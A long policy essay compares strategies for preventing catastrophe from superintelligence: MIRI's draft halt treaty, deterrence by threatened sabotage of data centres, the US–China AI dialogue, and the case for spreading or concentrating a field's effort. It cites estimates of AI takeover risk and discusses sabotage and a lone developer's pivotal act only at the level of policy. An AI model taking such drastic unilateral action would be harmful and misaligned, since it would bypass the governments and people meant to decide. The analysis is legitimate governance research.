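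The treaty works only if the United States and China come to fear superintelligence more than they fear each other, and if the most capable AI continues to need many specialised chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist yet. They think the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but that new methods of AI development could weaken it.

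MIRI's draft treaty keeps the veto that Baruch wanted to abolish. The United States and China would initially make up its Executive Council, which decides by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. To compensate, both would receive all the treaty body's data and run their own checks. Any party could also take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes, against a project aimed at superintelligence, as a last resort and without the Council's prior approval. The Council would review each action afterwards, but the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. So between those two countries, the treaty ultimately relies on the threat of force.

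Leaving the agreement would be difficult. A state would have to give twelve months' notice, surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and accept that others might still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows the reason for these conditions, but also that a determined state may leave anyway.

A treaty that only partly works would still delay superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a US–Chinese halt without global enforcement might last a couple of years. A five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially, though they doubt it would be enough. If the treaty is slowly failing, leaders who suspect a secret project may also abandon the agreement and build superintelligence first.

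### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a deterrence plan that requires no formal agreement between the major powers. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, and because each state expects this, none tries. The sabotage could begin with covert interference and escalate to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres.

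Rivals plausibly have a motive for sabotage, since they would see a bid for dominance as a threat to their existence. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that they might accept a risk of nuclear war to stop it. But deterrence also requires that states can detect a dangerous project in time and stop it, and that their threat outweighs what the other side hopes to gain.

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), MIRI doubts all three. Hendrycks has suggested a red line at fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems work on their own successors. Companies may approach that point gradually, with no single step that clearly justifies an attack. Rivals would also need to see inside the project. The plan would use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but MIRI points out that this is circular, since a state that can't see a violation can't credibly threaten to punish it.

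The two sides also disagree about timing. Some critics fear that superintelligence could follow automated research within days or weeks, which would make the red line useless. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers that most projections allow months or years, which would give rivals plenty of time. If *Pacing the Frontier* is right about how close automated research is, states may have to settle this question soon.

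Sabotage may also delay a project without stopping it. Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. If an attack disabled 11 per cent of a developer's chips, a 100-day training run would take about 112 days. Repeated attacks would cause longer delays. If a project needs 24 months of work and an attack at the end of each year destroys three months of progress, the project still finishes after 30 months. To stop it, rivals would have to destroy three months of progress every three months.

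Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence is useful even if it only slows a rival, because the rival has to spend money on protection and its refusal to back down warns everyone else. They want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can move to a verifiable regime. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise calls it implausible that deterrence would halt AI permanently. MAIM is therefore better understood as a way to reach an endgame than as a lasting endgame.

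Partial deterrence could be more dangerous than none. A state might protect its data centres against cyberattack but not against missiles. Its rivals could then stop its AI project only by bombing it, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* calls dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that any race to superintelligence would create this danger, with or without MAIM. That is a good reply to people who would race without deterrence, but it is weak against supporters of a treaty because they want to prevent the race.

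Deterrence does not entirely remove the need for an agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja say that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty but that more stable forms include verification and enforcement. MIRI suggests moving the red line back to chip production and large data centres, which are easier to monitor. MIRI's proposal and the more stable forms of MAIM both combine inspections with a threat of force, and they differ mainly over how far AI development may go before the threat applies.

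### Concentrated power

A successful joint project might give one organisation power over everyone else. Its members could require several governments to approve each major decision, but the members might still act together against the rest of the world. If the project's AI could stop all competitors, it might be impossible to remove the people in charge.

MIRI's treaty would concentrate power differently. Governments would track researchers and register chips, and the United States and China could amend the treaty for all its members. Scher and colleagues accept that authoritarian governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This argument is strongest for readers who think somebody could control such a system. If nobody could, as Scher and colleagues mostly fear, the danger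 is extinction rather than dictatorship. The argument is also weaker if AI progress slows, because the treaty's controls would then bring little benefit but could still be abused.

The same veto could keep the ban in force too long. The treaty has no expiry date, and the Council would have to agree to end it. If researchers learned to build superintelligence safely, a government that benefited from the ban could still refuse to lift it. An expiry date would solve this problem, but then either power could end the ban by refusing to renew it.

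Deterrence spreads power more widely, because several states can still stop one another. But a state that cannot sabotage its rivals has no influence on the outcome. Hendrycks and Khoja note that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work.

### Secret projects

Secret projects threaten all three plans, but large ones are hard to hide. Suppose each worker has an independent 0.2 per cent chance of reporting a project to another government. A project with 1,000 workers would have an 86 per cent chance of exposure, and one with 50 workers about a 10 per cent chance. A halt is therefore much easier to enforce while dangerous AI needs thousands of chips and many specialists. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could look for a completely different kind of AI without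 attracting attention.

A government could also break the treaty openly by seizing its monitored chips and starting to train before others had time to react. Destroying all AI chips and the factories that make them would be safer, since rebuilding might take a decade or more. But governments would lose the systems they already use, and the treaty would be even harder to win support for. MIRI's draft leaves the chips in place and relies on monitoring and political will.

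Secrecy is a particular problem for deterrence, which in its minimal form has no routine inspections. Members of the monopoly, by contrast, can see much of one another's work, which helps them detect cheating but also helps any member that cheats.

### The benefits people would lose

A halt would delay medicines, scientific discoveries and economic growth. Under the treaty, people could keep using existing AI systems and building narrow ones, such as software for self-driving cars. But they would give up the benefits of more capable general systems, and the United States would give up its lead in AI. A joint project could provide some of those benefits, while MAIM would let companies continue developing AI until they neared the red line.

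How much we lose by delaying superintelligence matters, even to people who take extinction seriously. Suppose we count only the 8 billion or so people alive today, and building superintelligence now has a 10 per cent chance of killing them all. Removing that risk would save 800 million lives on average. But about 60 million people die each year, and if safe superintelligence could prevent half of those deaths, 600 million people would die during a 20-year halt who could have been saved. The halt would save more lives than it loses if it removed all of the risk, but not if it removed only half, which would save 400 million. These assumptions favour building superintelligence, and the halt looks much better if we also count future generations.

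Scher and colleagues support a halt even if the chance of extinction is "only" 10 per cent, because governments go to great lengths to prevent much smaller risks in fields such as nuclear power. That comparison is a persuasive argument for acting, but it does not show how long a halt should last. Governments would review the proposed treaty every three years, which would at least give them a regular occasion to weigh the remaining danger against the downsides of waiting.

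### Which early steps are useful anyway

A bet on one endgame is less fragile if the work is still useful after the endgame becomes unreachable. The three proposals share some early steps, and these differ a lot in what they would leave behind:

| Early step | Proposal | Value if the endgame is never reached |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline between governments | Treaty, deterrence | High: an accident is less likely to look like an attack |
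| Tracking of advanced chips | All three | Fairly high: helps to enforce export controls and domestic rules |
| Research on ways to check what chips are doing | All three | Fairly high: most later agreements would need it |
| Shared research centre | Monopoly | Mixed: could improve safety but spread dangerous skills |
| Moving private chips into monitored facilities | Treaty, monopoly | Low: expensive, though it may prevent some misuse |
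| Ban on research into better training methods | Treaty, monopoly | Low or negative: researchers may move to countries that did not join |
| Cyberweapons aimed at rival data centres | Deterrence | Mixed: gives leverage but frightens rivals |
| Leaving data centres open to sabotage | Deterrence | Negative: thieves and terrorists may get in too |

MIRI's treaty does fairly well because most of its useful steps come first. Scher and colleagues sketch a path that starts with joint declarations, shared information and research on verification. The United States and China would then set up secure channels, tell each other about their most important AI systems once a year and give notice of very large training runs. Binding limits come only in the later stages, so a campaign that stalled before then would still have achieved something.

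But supporters could lose this advantage by holding out for the full treaty. In 1946 each side insisted on a complete settlement, with the steps in the order that suited it, and they got neither a ban nor a smaller agreement. A campaign that treats a hotline or a chip register as a distraction would repeat that mistake.

The joint project is the most fragile of the three. Its safest early steps are the ones it shares with the treaty. Its only unique step, bringing rival researchers together, could help states compete if the project collapses. A shared centre that studies only safety would be less risky but also a smaller step towards a monopoly.

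Deterrence is easy to start, since intelligence agencies already spy on foreign AI developers. However, it conflicts with one of the most popular common measures, better security at AI developers. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden AI projects against sabotage in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. A company might protect its models from theft while leaving its power supply exposed, but many defences against thieves also keep out saboteurs. A government that wants both deterrence and security will have to decide which attacks to leave possible.

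### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China are much closer to a hotline than to any of the three endgames. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), they agreed at their summit in late September 2026 to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, notes that the White House announcement gave no start date for the planned incident channel and didn't define which incidents would count or what each side would disclose.

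China called its AI dialogue with the US an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Shared testing methods could eventually help inspectors, but neither country has agreed to let the other inspect anything.

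Even the incident channel requires domestic action first. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and probably assign technical staff. The United States still has no such reporting law.

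Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. The United States is ahead in AI and does not want to give up its lead. China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so it does not want to accept a limit that might preserve that lead. Baruch and Gromyko faced a similar problem, although the Americans then had a working bomb and the Soviet Union had none. VOA reports that Trump doesn't want to share the American technological lead with China, which for now rules out a joint project.

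The dialogue fits the other two plans better. MIRI lists a hotline among the steps governments could take immediately, and a hotline could also carry the warnings about red lines that deterrence requires. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline only in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis and 17 years after the Baruch Plan. With AI, the hotline may come before any comprehensive plan. Supporters of a treaty can now watch for two further steps: laws in both countries that make companies report serious incidents, and an agreement to give notice of the largest training runs.

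## Spreading a field's effort across rival endgames

An organisation that campaigns for a moratorium, designs a joint AI project and works on deterrence will probably do none of them well. But three organisations could take one each. Their field might then be robust even though each organisation has bet on a single endgame, because it would still have two plans if one failed. Such a division of a field's people and money among several endgames is a *portfolio*.

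The proposal seems to answer both objections. Nobody has to water down a bold plan to suit everyone else, and one mistaken view of the world doesn't ruin the whole field. It also keeps the field from relying on one long chain of assumptions. The forum post *We need breadth first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions that must all hold for Google's April 2025 AI safety plan to succeed. A second plan helps if it doesn't rely on the same conditions.

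The distinction between a set of conditional plans and a portfolio matters here, although Convergence Analysis remarks in a footnote that it isn't important and that planners could also describe a robust set of conditional plans as a portfolio. A planner with a conditional plan can pursue one endgame at a time and change course when the evidence changes, whereas a field with a portfolio pursues several at once. The field therefore spends effort on plans it will never need, and the plans can interfere with one another.

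Convergence's rule for choosing actions partly allows a field to spread its effort across endgames. When few actions serve several endgames, planners may back either one endgame or a small group of compatible ones, but not a mix of incompatible ones. The rule doesn't cover how to choose between these two options. That choice depends on how much each extra unit of effort achieves.

### Dividing 100 units of effort

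Suppose a field has 100 units of effort to divide between two endgames, and reaching either one is enough to avoid catastrophe. If the chances of reaching them are *a* and *b*, and these are independent, the chance of reaching at least one is:

1 − (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)

With diminishing returns, the chance of reaching an endgame might be 0.4 times the square root of its share of the effort. An endgame that gets all the effort then has a 40 per cent chance, and one that gets half has a 28 per cent chance, because the first half of the effort adds much more than the second. Splitting the effort evenly between two endgames is therefore better, since it gives the field about a 49 per cent chance of reaching at least one.

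If the two efforts obstruct each other so that each cuts the other's chance by a third, both chances fall to about 19 per cent and the combined chance to about 34 per cent, which is worse than backing one endgame. An even split is better than backing one endgame only if each effort cuts the other's chance by less than about a fifth.

Small efforts may also achieve almost nothing. Suppose an endgame has a 40 per cent chance of success if it gets at least 60 units of effort, a 5 per cent chance if it gets fewer, and no chance if it gets none. An even split that leaves two such endgames with fewer than 60 units each then gives only about a 10 per cent chance that either succeeds.

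| Assumption | Everything on one endgame | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | 40% | 49% |
| Diminishing returns, and each effort cuts the other's chance by a third | 40% | 34% |
| Small efforts achieve little | 40% | 10% |

In the last case, the field could also put 60 units into one endgame and 40 into the other. This gives a 43 per cent chance, slightly better than concentrating. If the field grew to 120 units, it could make two full efforts, which would raise its chance to 64 per cent. A small field may therefore be right to concentrate and a larger one right to diversify, even if they agree about everything else.

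These figures depend on the two endgames failing independently. Suppose instead that both need governments to take the danger of AI seriously, that there is an even chance governments will, and that each endgame's overall chance of success is the same as before. With diminishing returns, an even split then gives about a 41 per cent chance of success instead of 49, barely more than concentrating on one endgame. The second endgame adds little because it usually fails for the same reason as the first.

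### How funders justify diversification

Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has defended spreading its money since Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification (2016)* set out the policy. Under the current version, described in Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, it divides its money among four "worldviews", or sets of assumptions about what matters and how to achieve it. One favours measurable gains in human health and wellbeing, another the prevention of global catastrophes, a third scientific and technological progress, and the last gives weight to animals. These worldviews are much broader than AI endgames, so only some of the reasoning carries over.

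The main reason to diversify is moral disagreement. Someone who thinks that animal suffering matters even a little may rate work against factory farming far above work on global health, while someone who thinks it doesn't matter at all will consider the same work worthless. Coefficient Giving doubts that a neutral scale exists for comparing such views. Moral disagreement is a weak reason to diversify among AI endgames, because their supporters mostly want to prevent the same catastrophe and disagree about facts, such as whether China would keep to a treaty. They also disagree about some values, including how much power an international body should have.

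The argument from diminishing returns applies better to AI endgames. Coefficient Giving argues that each worldview offers a limited number of excellent opportunities, so a funder who backs only one will eventually fund weak projects while strong ones elsewhere go unfunded. *Worldview Diversification*, published by Good Ventures, long Coefficient Giving's main funder, gives an example in which ten times the money might do only twice as much good. If returns to work on AI endgames diminished that quickly, an even split between the two would give a 54 per cent chance.

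But this argument fails if returns don't diminish. *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* shows that a funder should then give everything to the cause that looks best on average, even if unsure which is best. In the example, an even split would give only 36 per cent if each endgame's chance rose in direct proportion to its share of the effort.

The argument is also weak if one endgame is much more promising than the other. Suppose returns diminish as in the first case, but the second endgame would have only a 10 per cent chance even with all 100 units. An even split then gives 33 per cent, while putting everything into the first endgame gives 40 per cent. The best division, about 98 units to 2, adds only about half a percentage point to that 40 per cent.

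In practice, planners rarely know the prospects this well, which is another reason to spread effort. *On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty* (Gutfraind, 2023) cites research in which investors who divided their money evenly among assets did better than those who tried to estimate each asset's performance from limited data. Planners have even less data on AI endgames. Unlike most investments, however, efforts toward rival endgames may obstruct one another, and a small effort may return proportionally less than a large one.

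Coefficient Giving adds that working in several areas makes it easier to redirect money when its views change, as they have over the past decade. It also thinks smaller donors, and donors with more conviction, can sensibly concentrate on one area. This fits the proposal well, since the largest funders could keep the field balanced while everyone else specialised. But a mistake by one large funder could then unbalance the whole field.

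Fixed budgets for rival camps can waste money too. Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, points out that a funder who simply divides money among worldviews may miss changes that would make the results strictly better. Suppose supporters of a moratorium and of an international monopoly each spend 10 units on ways to check what chips are doing. If one joint project could give both camps the same research for 12 units, the field would save 8. Camps could find such savings by trading with one another, but Sempere regards trading as a patch on an approach that probably has deeper problems.

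### How large the field is

AI governance is a small field, so it matters in practice whether small efforts achieve much. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, cites an estimate of about 500 people in roughly 45 non-technical organisations. For AI governance in the United States, it cites 202.5 full-time-equivalent researchers and 55.75 full-time-equivalent advocates, or about 3.6 researchers per advocate. These counts sort people by the work they do, so they don't show how the field divides its people or money among endgames.

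The CeSIA post argues for at least one advocate per researcher, and perhaps three. Equal numbers would require moving about 73 people from research to advocacy. The post's author runs an organisation that does this kind of advocacy and advises readers to discount the argument accordingly.

The post's evidence suggests that scattered advocacy achieves little. In one study it cites, ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the best persuasion methods known, changed people's attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. A single meeting with a busy official probably does even less. The post argues that officials need to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people, and that funders should stop rejecting projects because someone else is already doing similar work.

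If that is right, persuasion resembles the case in which small efforts do almost nothing. The post estimates that perhaps five people in France meet policymakers and journalists about these risks. If each promoted a different endgame, none might be heard often enough to have any effect. But much of what officials need to hear is that the danger is real and near, which supporters of almost any endgame can tell them. A small field could therefore agree on how to describe the problem while its members work on different solutions.

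### Endgames that help or obstruct one another

*Strategic Perspectives on Long-term AI Governance* lists where different strategies strengthen or trade off against one another among the field's open questions. Some of the main pairs are fairly clear:

| Pair | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium and defensive acceleration | Help | A halt gives defenders time, and better defences limit the harm from a secret project |
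| Moratorium and international monopoly | Help at first | Both need chip tracking and inspections, but they conflict over whether anyone may build advanced AI |
| Treaty and deterrence | Mixed | A threat of sabotage can discourage cheating but also frighten the other side |
| Treaty and national race | Obstruct | A state that races gives its rivals reason to doubt its promises |
| Moratorium and AI Leviathan | Obstruct at first | Somebody has to build the kind of system that a moratorium forbids, though a finished Leviathan could enforce one |

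A planner can sometimes change how two strategies interact. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed AI scenarios, wants the United States and China to slow down together under a verified agreement. He also wants data centres built during the slowdown to be destroyed if the agreement breaks down, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Otherwise the two countries would resume the race with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much computing power. The threat of destruction supports the treaty because neither side can use the slowdown to prepare for a faster race.

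Organisations can also obstruct one another through their public statements. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* warns that when groups with similar aims call each other wrong or stupid, they largely cancel out each other's messages and give outsiders an excuse to ignore them all. *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI* adds that policymakers faced with a "buffet of expert opinions" will choose whichever suits their biases. For instance, a senator who dislikes regulation could cite critics of a moratorium without supporting anything those critics recommend.

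Open disagreement can still be useful, because organisations that hide their objections may all back a plan with an obvious flaw. Organisations could reduce the harm from disagreeing publicly by saying which steps they all support before they argue about the rest.

### Plans A to D

Some planners sort strategies by how much political will each requires. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses a scale from Plan A to Plan D. The scale also appears in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026 that its authors call "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The blogger Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, gives short descriptions of the four plans and of a fifth, Plan S:

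| Plan | What happens |
|---|---|
| A | The United States and China agree to slow down, and each checks that the other is complying |
| B | The United States tries to sabotage China's AI projects to gain time |
| C | The leading developer uses up its lead to work on safety |
| D | Developers race to superintelligence |
| S | Governments shut down the development of superintelligence |

According to the CeSIA post, Greenblatt first put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 per cent under Plan D, in which perhaps ten people at each company are trying to put safety measures in place, and at about 7 per cent under Plan A. He has since raised the Plan A figure to about 19 per cent. Kokotajlo sees about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe under Plan A. These are personal judgements, and Greenblatt's revision shows how unsettled they are.

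The scenario gives Plan A, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 per cent chance, which is a strong reason for the field to prepare for other plans as well. Suppose Plan A has a 10 per cent chance and the world otherwise follows Plan D. Using Greenblatt's later figures, the overall risk of a takeover is about 42 per cent. Technical work that reduced the risk under Plan D from 45 to 40 per cent would lower the overall risk by 4.5 percentage points. Advocates would have to raise the chance of Plan A from 10 to about 27 per cent to achieve the same reduction.

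Some people think advocates could increase political will, and the CeSIA post criticises the scale for treating it as fixed. The calculation also leaves out Plans B and C. Including them would probably reduce the estimated value of advocacy for Plan A, since the world might do better than Plan D even without an agreement.

Much of the work for Plan A would be useful even if the full plan never happened. Greenblatt thinks the plan would still work fairly well if implemented only partly or poorly, because verification and very strong transparency would achieve a lot alone. Kokotajlo's list of smaller steps includes chip tracking, whistleblower protections and a limit, perhaps 20 per cent, on the share of computing power that companies may use for research. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

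Supporters of Plan S can also back some of this work. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would succeed as written, but thinks it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut development down. *AI 2040* is sympathetic to Plan S but doesn't recommend it, because it predicts that a shutdown agreement would be unstable and hard to win support for. Supporters of the two plans could therefore work together for years before they had to settle this disagreement.

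Other combinations are much harder. Sabotage under Plan B would damage the trust that Plan A needs. Plan C conflicts with Plan A more subtly. Plan A calls for companies to publish almost everything about their AI research and let competitors catch up, so a company that did this in the hope of an agreement would have less of a lead to use up if the agreement never came. The AI Futures Project has still worked on Plan C, and *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises its draft advice for a responsible leading company under that plan. Writing such advice does little harm to Plan A, far less than keeping research secret to protect a lead.

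### The barbell

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, recommends a *barbell* portfolio to investors who distrust forecasts. The investor puts most of the money, perhaps 90 per cent, into very safe assets such as short-term government debt, a small part into very risky bets, and little in between. If every bet fails, the investor loses only 10 per cent, but a single success may pay back many times its stake. Taleb avoids the middle because investors can easily misjudge assets that seem moderately risky.

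For AI, the safe end would be common measures such as better security at developers. The extreme end might include a campaign for a worldwide moratorium or an unusual line of alignment research. Gutfraind's catalogue of more than 110 strategies for handling uncertainty includes a similar idea, "unicorn hunting", which means seeking bets that usually return little but occasionally return a great deal.

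The analogy fails when a bet can cause unlimited loss. An investor who puts 10 per cent into shares or options can't lose more than that, but a cheap AI project might cause a catastrophe for everyone. Suppose the safe measures give humanity a 70 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the field spends the rest of its money on ten independent bold projects. Each has a 2 per cent chance of removing all the remaining danger and a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

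Together, these bets lower the chance of avoiding catastrophe to about 68 per cent, even though success is twice as likely as disaster. A success helps only in the 30 per cent of futures that would otherwise have gone wrong, while a disaster does harm in the 70 per cent that would have gone well.

Coefficient Giving argues that philanthropists can take bigger risks than investors because philanthropy has no equivalent of bankruptcy. The argument holds when the worst outcome is that a grant achieves nothing, but not when the grant could help cause a catastrophe.

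A field could still use a barbell if it limited the extreme end to bets that can't do much damage. Drafting a treaty or exploring an unlikely theory usually wastes only time and money when it fails. Larger campaigns are riskier, since a failed moratorium might slow only the most careful developers. One developer's attempt to shut down all the others most clearly doesn't belong in a barbell, even if preparing for it takes few resources.

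The barbell also leaves out options that are neither very safe nor long shots, and these may include some of the best in AI governance. A partial version of Plan A is one such option, and a research institute on the scale of a "CERN for AI" is another. Taleb's advice makes sense for an investor who can buy safe government debt, but AI planners have no equivalent, because the common measures may leave a high risk of catastrophe.

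### The unilateralist's curse

A portfolio of bold organisations creates a further danger, even if all of them mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider groups in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. If each member acts on personal judgement, the group will take such steps more often than it should, because it takes only one member who overestimates the benefits. Suppose ten actors consider a harmful act, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of judging it to be good. The chance that at least one of them does it is:

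1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 40%

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder may well have paid too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

The same arithmetic makes a portfolio attractive. If ten independent projects each have a 5 per cent chance of success, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. Adding organisations is therefore good when a single success can help everyone and failures stay contained, but bad when a single mistake can harm everyone.

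The curse affects some endgames much more than others. A treaty campaign is fairly safe, because even a misguided one succeeds only if governments agree. But one developer could attempt a pivotal act or release a dangerous model on its own, and the others might be unable to undo it.

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage actors from taking such steps alone. One version would require at least three of the ten actors to judge the act good before any of them did it, which would cut the chance of the harmful act from 40 per cent to about 1 per cent.

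But the rule would also block some good acts. If each actor had a 30 per cent chance of recognising a beneficial act, at least one would recognise it 97 per cent of the time, but three or more would recognise it only 62 per cent of the time. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone, and notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that the historical record doesn't clearly support their principle. But past cases may be a poor guide to AI, because few past mistakes could have caused human extinction.

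Agreement is also a weaker safeguard if the actors think alike. If all ten read the same research and make the same mistakes, the chance of the harmful act is closer to 5 per cent than to 40, but a vote among them will hardly ever prevent it. A field that deliberately supports different views of AI would get more independent judgements, which would make voting more useful and acting alone more dangerous.

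The field could apply the rule only to steps that others can't undo and leave campaigns and most research unrestricted. This would preserve much of the benefit of bold organisations, but nobody has the authority to enforce the rule. Organisations confident enough to take an irreversible step alone may also be the least willing to let others stop them.

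## What is gained by committing to one clear endgame

Committing to one endgame may improve its odds, because people join a campaign more readily when they know its goal and expect others to join too. A portfolio approach treats those odds as fixed. Defenders of commitment claim four benefits: clearer priorities inside an organisation, easier recruitment and public support, a focal point for people who can't negotiate everything, and credibility from giving up the alternatives.

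### Clearer priorities

Committing to one endgame can make priorities clearer, which Convergence Analysis calls "strategic clarity". It argues that planners usually find it easier to bring about one outcome than to avoid several. It compares this to chess, where many beginners find it easier to learn the London system than to learn every opening trap separately. The London system is an arrangement of pieces that they can set up without thinking much about their opponent's moves. Convergence Analysis also thinks that organisations with explicit endgames may accidentally undermine one another less often.

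The chess example supports commitment less than it seems to. Beginners like the London system because it works tolerably against almost any reply, so it is closer to a robust strategy than to a bet.

Psychologists have better evidence. *Goal Setting and Task Performance* (Locke, Shaw and colleagues, 1981) reviewed a decade of experiments and found that in 90 per cent of them, people with specific, challenging goals did better than people with easy goals, no goals or instructions to do their best. Later reviews found a smaller effect on complex tasks, and work on AI endgames is very complex. The experimenters also chose the goals, so the results don't show that a clear goal helps people notice when it is the wrong one. An organisation committed to a moratorium can quickly turn down projects that don't serve that goal, but it may be slow to look into evidence that inspectors could no longer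 enforce a moratorium.

### Recruits and supporters

Visible commitments may attract staff. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many people joined Anthropic, the company he runs, because of a responsible practice it was known for. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that this was their reason. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

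thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but worries that candidates may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would give its competitors a false impression. Amodei is also describing his own company, and his examples are safety practices rather than endgames.

The campaign around *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is a closer test. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue for an international halt to work on superintelligence. It became a New York Times bestseller, which suggests that a stark message can reach far beyond specialists. But buying the book doesn't commit anyone to supporting a halt, and no major government has adopted one. The book's website also asks readers to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 people make the same pledge.

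A simple game shows why that condition could matter. Suppose that joining a campaign is worth 10 to a supporter if enough others join for it to succeed, and nothing if they don't. Staying out is worth 4 in either case. If *p* is the chance of success, the supporter should join when:

10*p* > 4

People join once they think the campaign is more than 40 per cent likely to succeed. If everyone expects it to fail, everyone stays out and it does fail, even though they would all have been better off if they had all joined.

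A clear public demand can change these expectations. Suppose supporters first think the campaign has a 30 per cent chance of success, and then tens of thousands of people sign its statement. If campaigns that succeed are twice as likely to attract that many signatures as those that fail, supporters should now put the chance at about 46 per cent, and they join. The list of signatures has to be public because each supporter also needs to know that the others have seen it.

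Signatures are weaker evidence when signing is easy. If people give up 0.5 rather than 4 by signing, they will sign whenever the chance of success is above 5 per cent. A long list of signatures then shows that many people like the demand, but not that they would give up a weekend or a job for it.

A conditional pledge largely solves the problem of going first. Nobody has to march unless 100,000 people have pledged, so supporters who doubt that the march will happen risk very little by signing up. People may still break their word, so 100,000 pledges could produce a much smaller crowd.

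### A focal point

People who can't discuss a choice often settle on whichever option stands out. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The only advantage of these answers was that each person expected the other to think of them.

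A prominent demand can do the same for a campaign, while rival demands can split it. Let *c* be the chance that a united campaign would succeed and *s* the chance that other supporters settle on a particular demand. If a divided campaign always fails, a supporter should join behind that demand when:

*s* × *c* > 0.4

| Chance that others settle on the demand | United campaign has a 70% chance | United campaign has a 50% chance |
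|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70%: join | 50%: join |
| 60% | 42%: join | 30%: stay out |
| 50% | 35%: stay out | 25%: stay out |

If two demands are equally popular, nobody joins a campaign for either, even if everyone would happily accept either one. If a united campaign has a 70 per cent chance of success, people will join once a demand has only about a 57 per cent chance of becoming the favourite. A bestselling book or a few famous signatories might be enough to raise a demand's chance to that level, whether or not it is the better demand.

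A clear demand can also drive people away. Suppose a campaign needs 60 of 100 potential supporters. A campaign for a complete ban can still succeed if 30 of the 100 object to it, but not if 45 do. In that case, a vaguer demand that keeps everyone together might do better.

Schelling thought that rival states could also settle on limits this way, and that "no poison gas" was a much easier limit to observe than "some gas", because any amount between none and all needs explaining. Campaigners against superintelligence have a slogan as simple as "no gas", but no limit as obvious. Outsiders may not be able to tell when a system has become superintelligent. Negotiators can set an exact limit on computing power, but 10<sup>24</sup> operations is no more obvious a choice than 10<sup>25</sup>. One clear endgame may therefore unite the public but not help negotiators much.

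### Giving up the alternatives

Schelling also argued that negotiators can sometimes gain by making it impossible for themselves to back down. Suppose a government would lose 3 if it granted a partial measure, 6 if it granted a full ban and 8 if protests continued. If it expects the campaigners to accept the partial measure, it will offer that. If they can't accept anything less than a ban, it will grant the ban to end the protests.

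But if the government would lose only 5 from the protests, it will put up with them, and the campaigners will get nothing. If the partial measure is worth 4 to them and the ban 10, they should give up the partial measure only if they think the government is more than 40 per cent likely to yield.

Few AI campaigners are in such a strong position. President Trump has so far lost little by rejecting a slowdown, so a campaign that refused all smaller measures would probably get nothing from his administration. Commitment could be more useful to a state or a leading company, which has something others want. But the state or company would still have to show that it couldn't quietly abandon the commitment.

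### The nuclear freeze and the landmine ban

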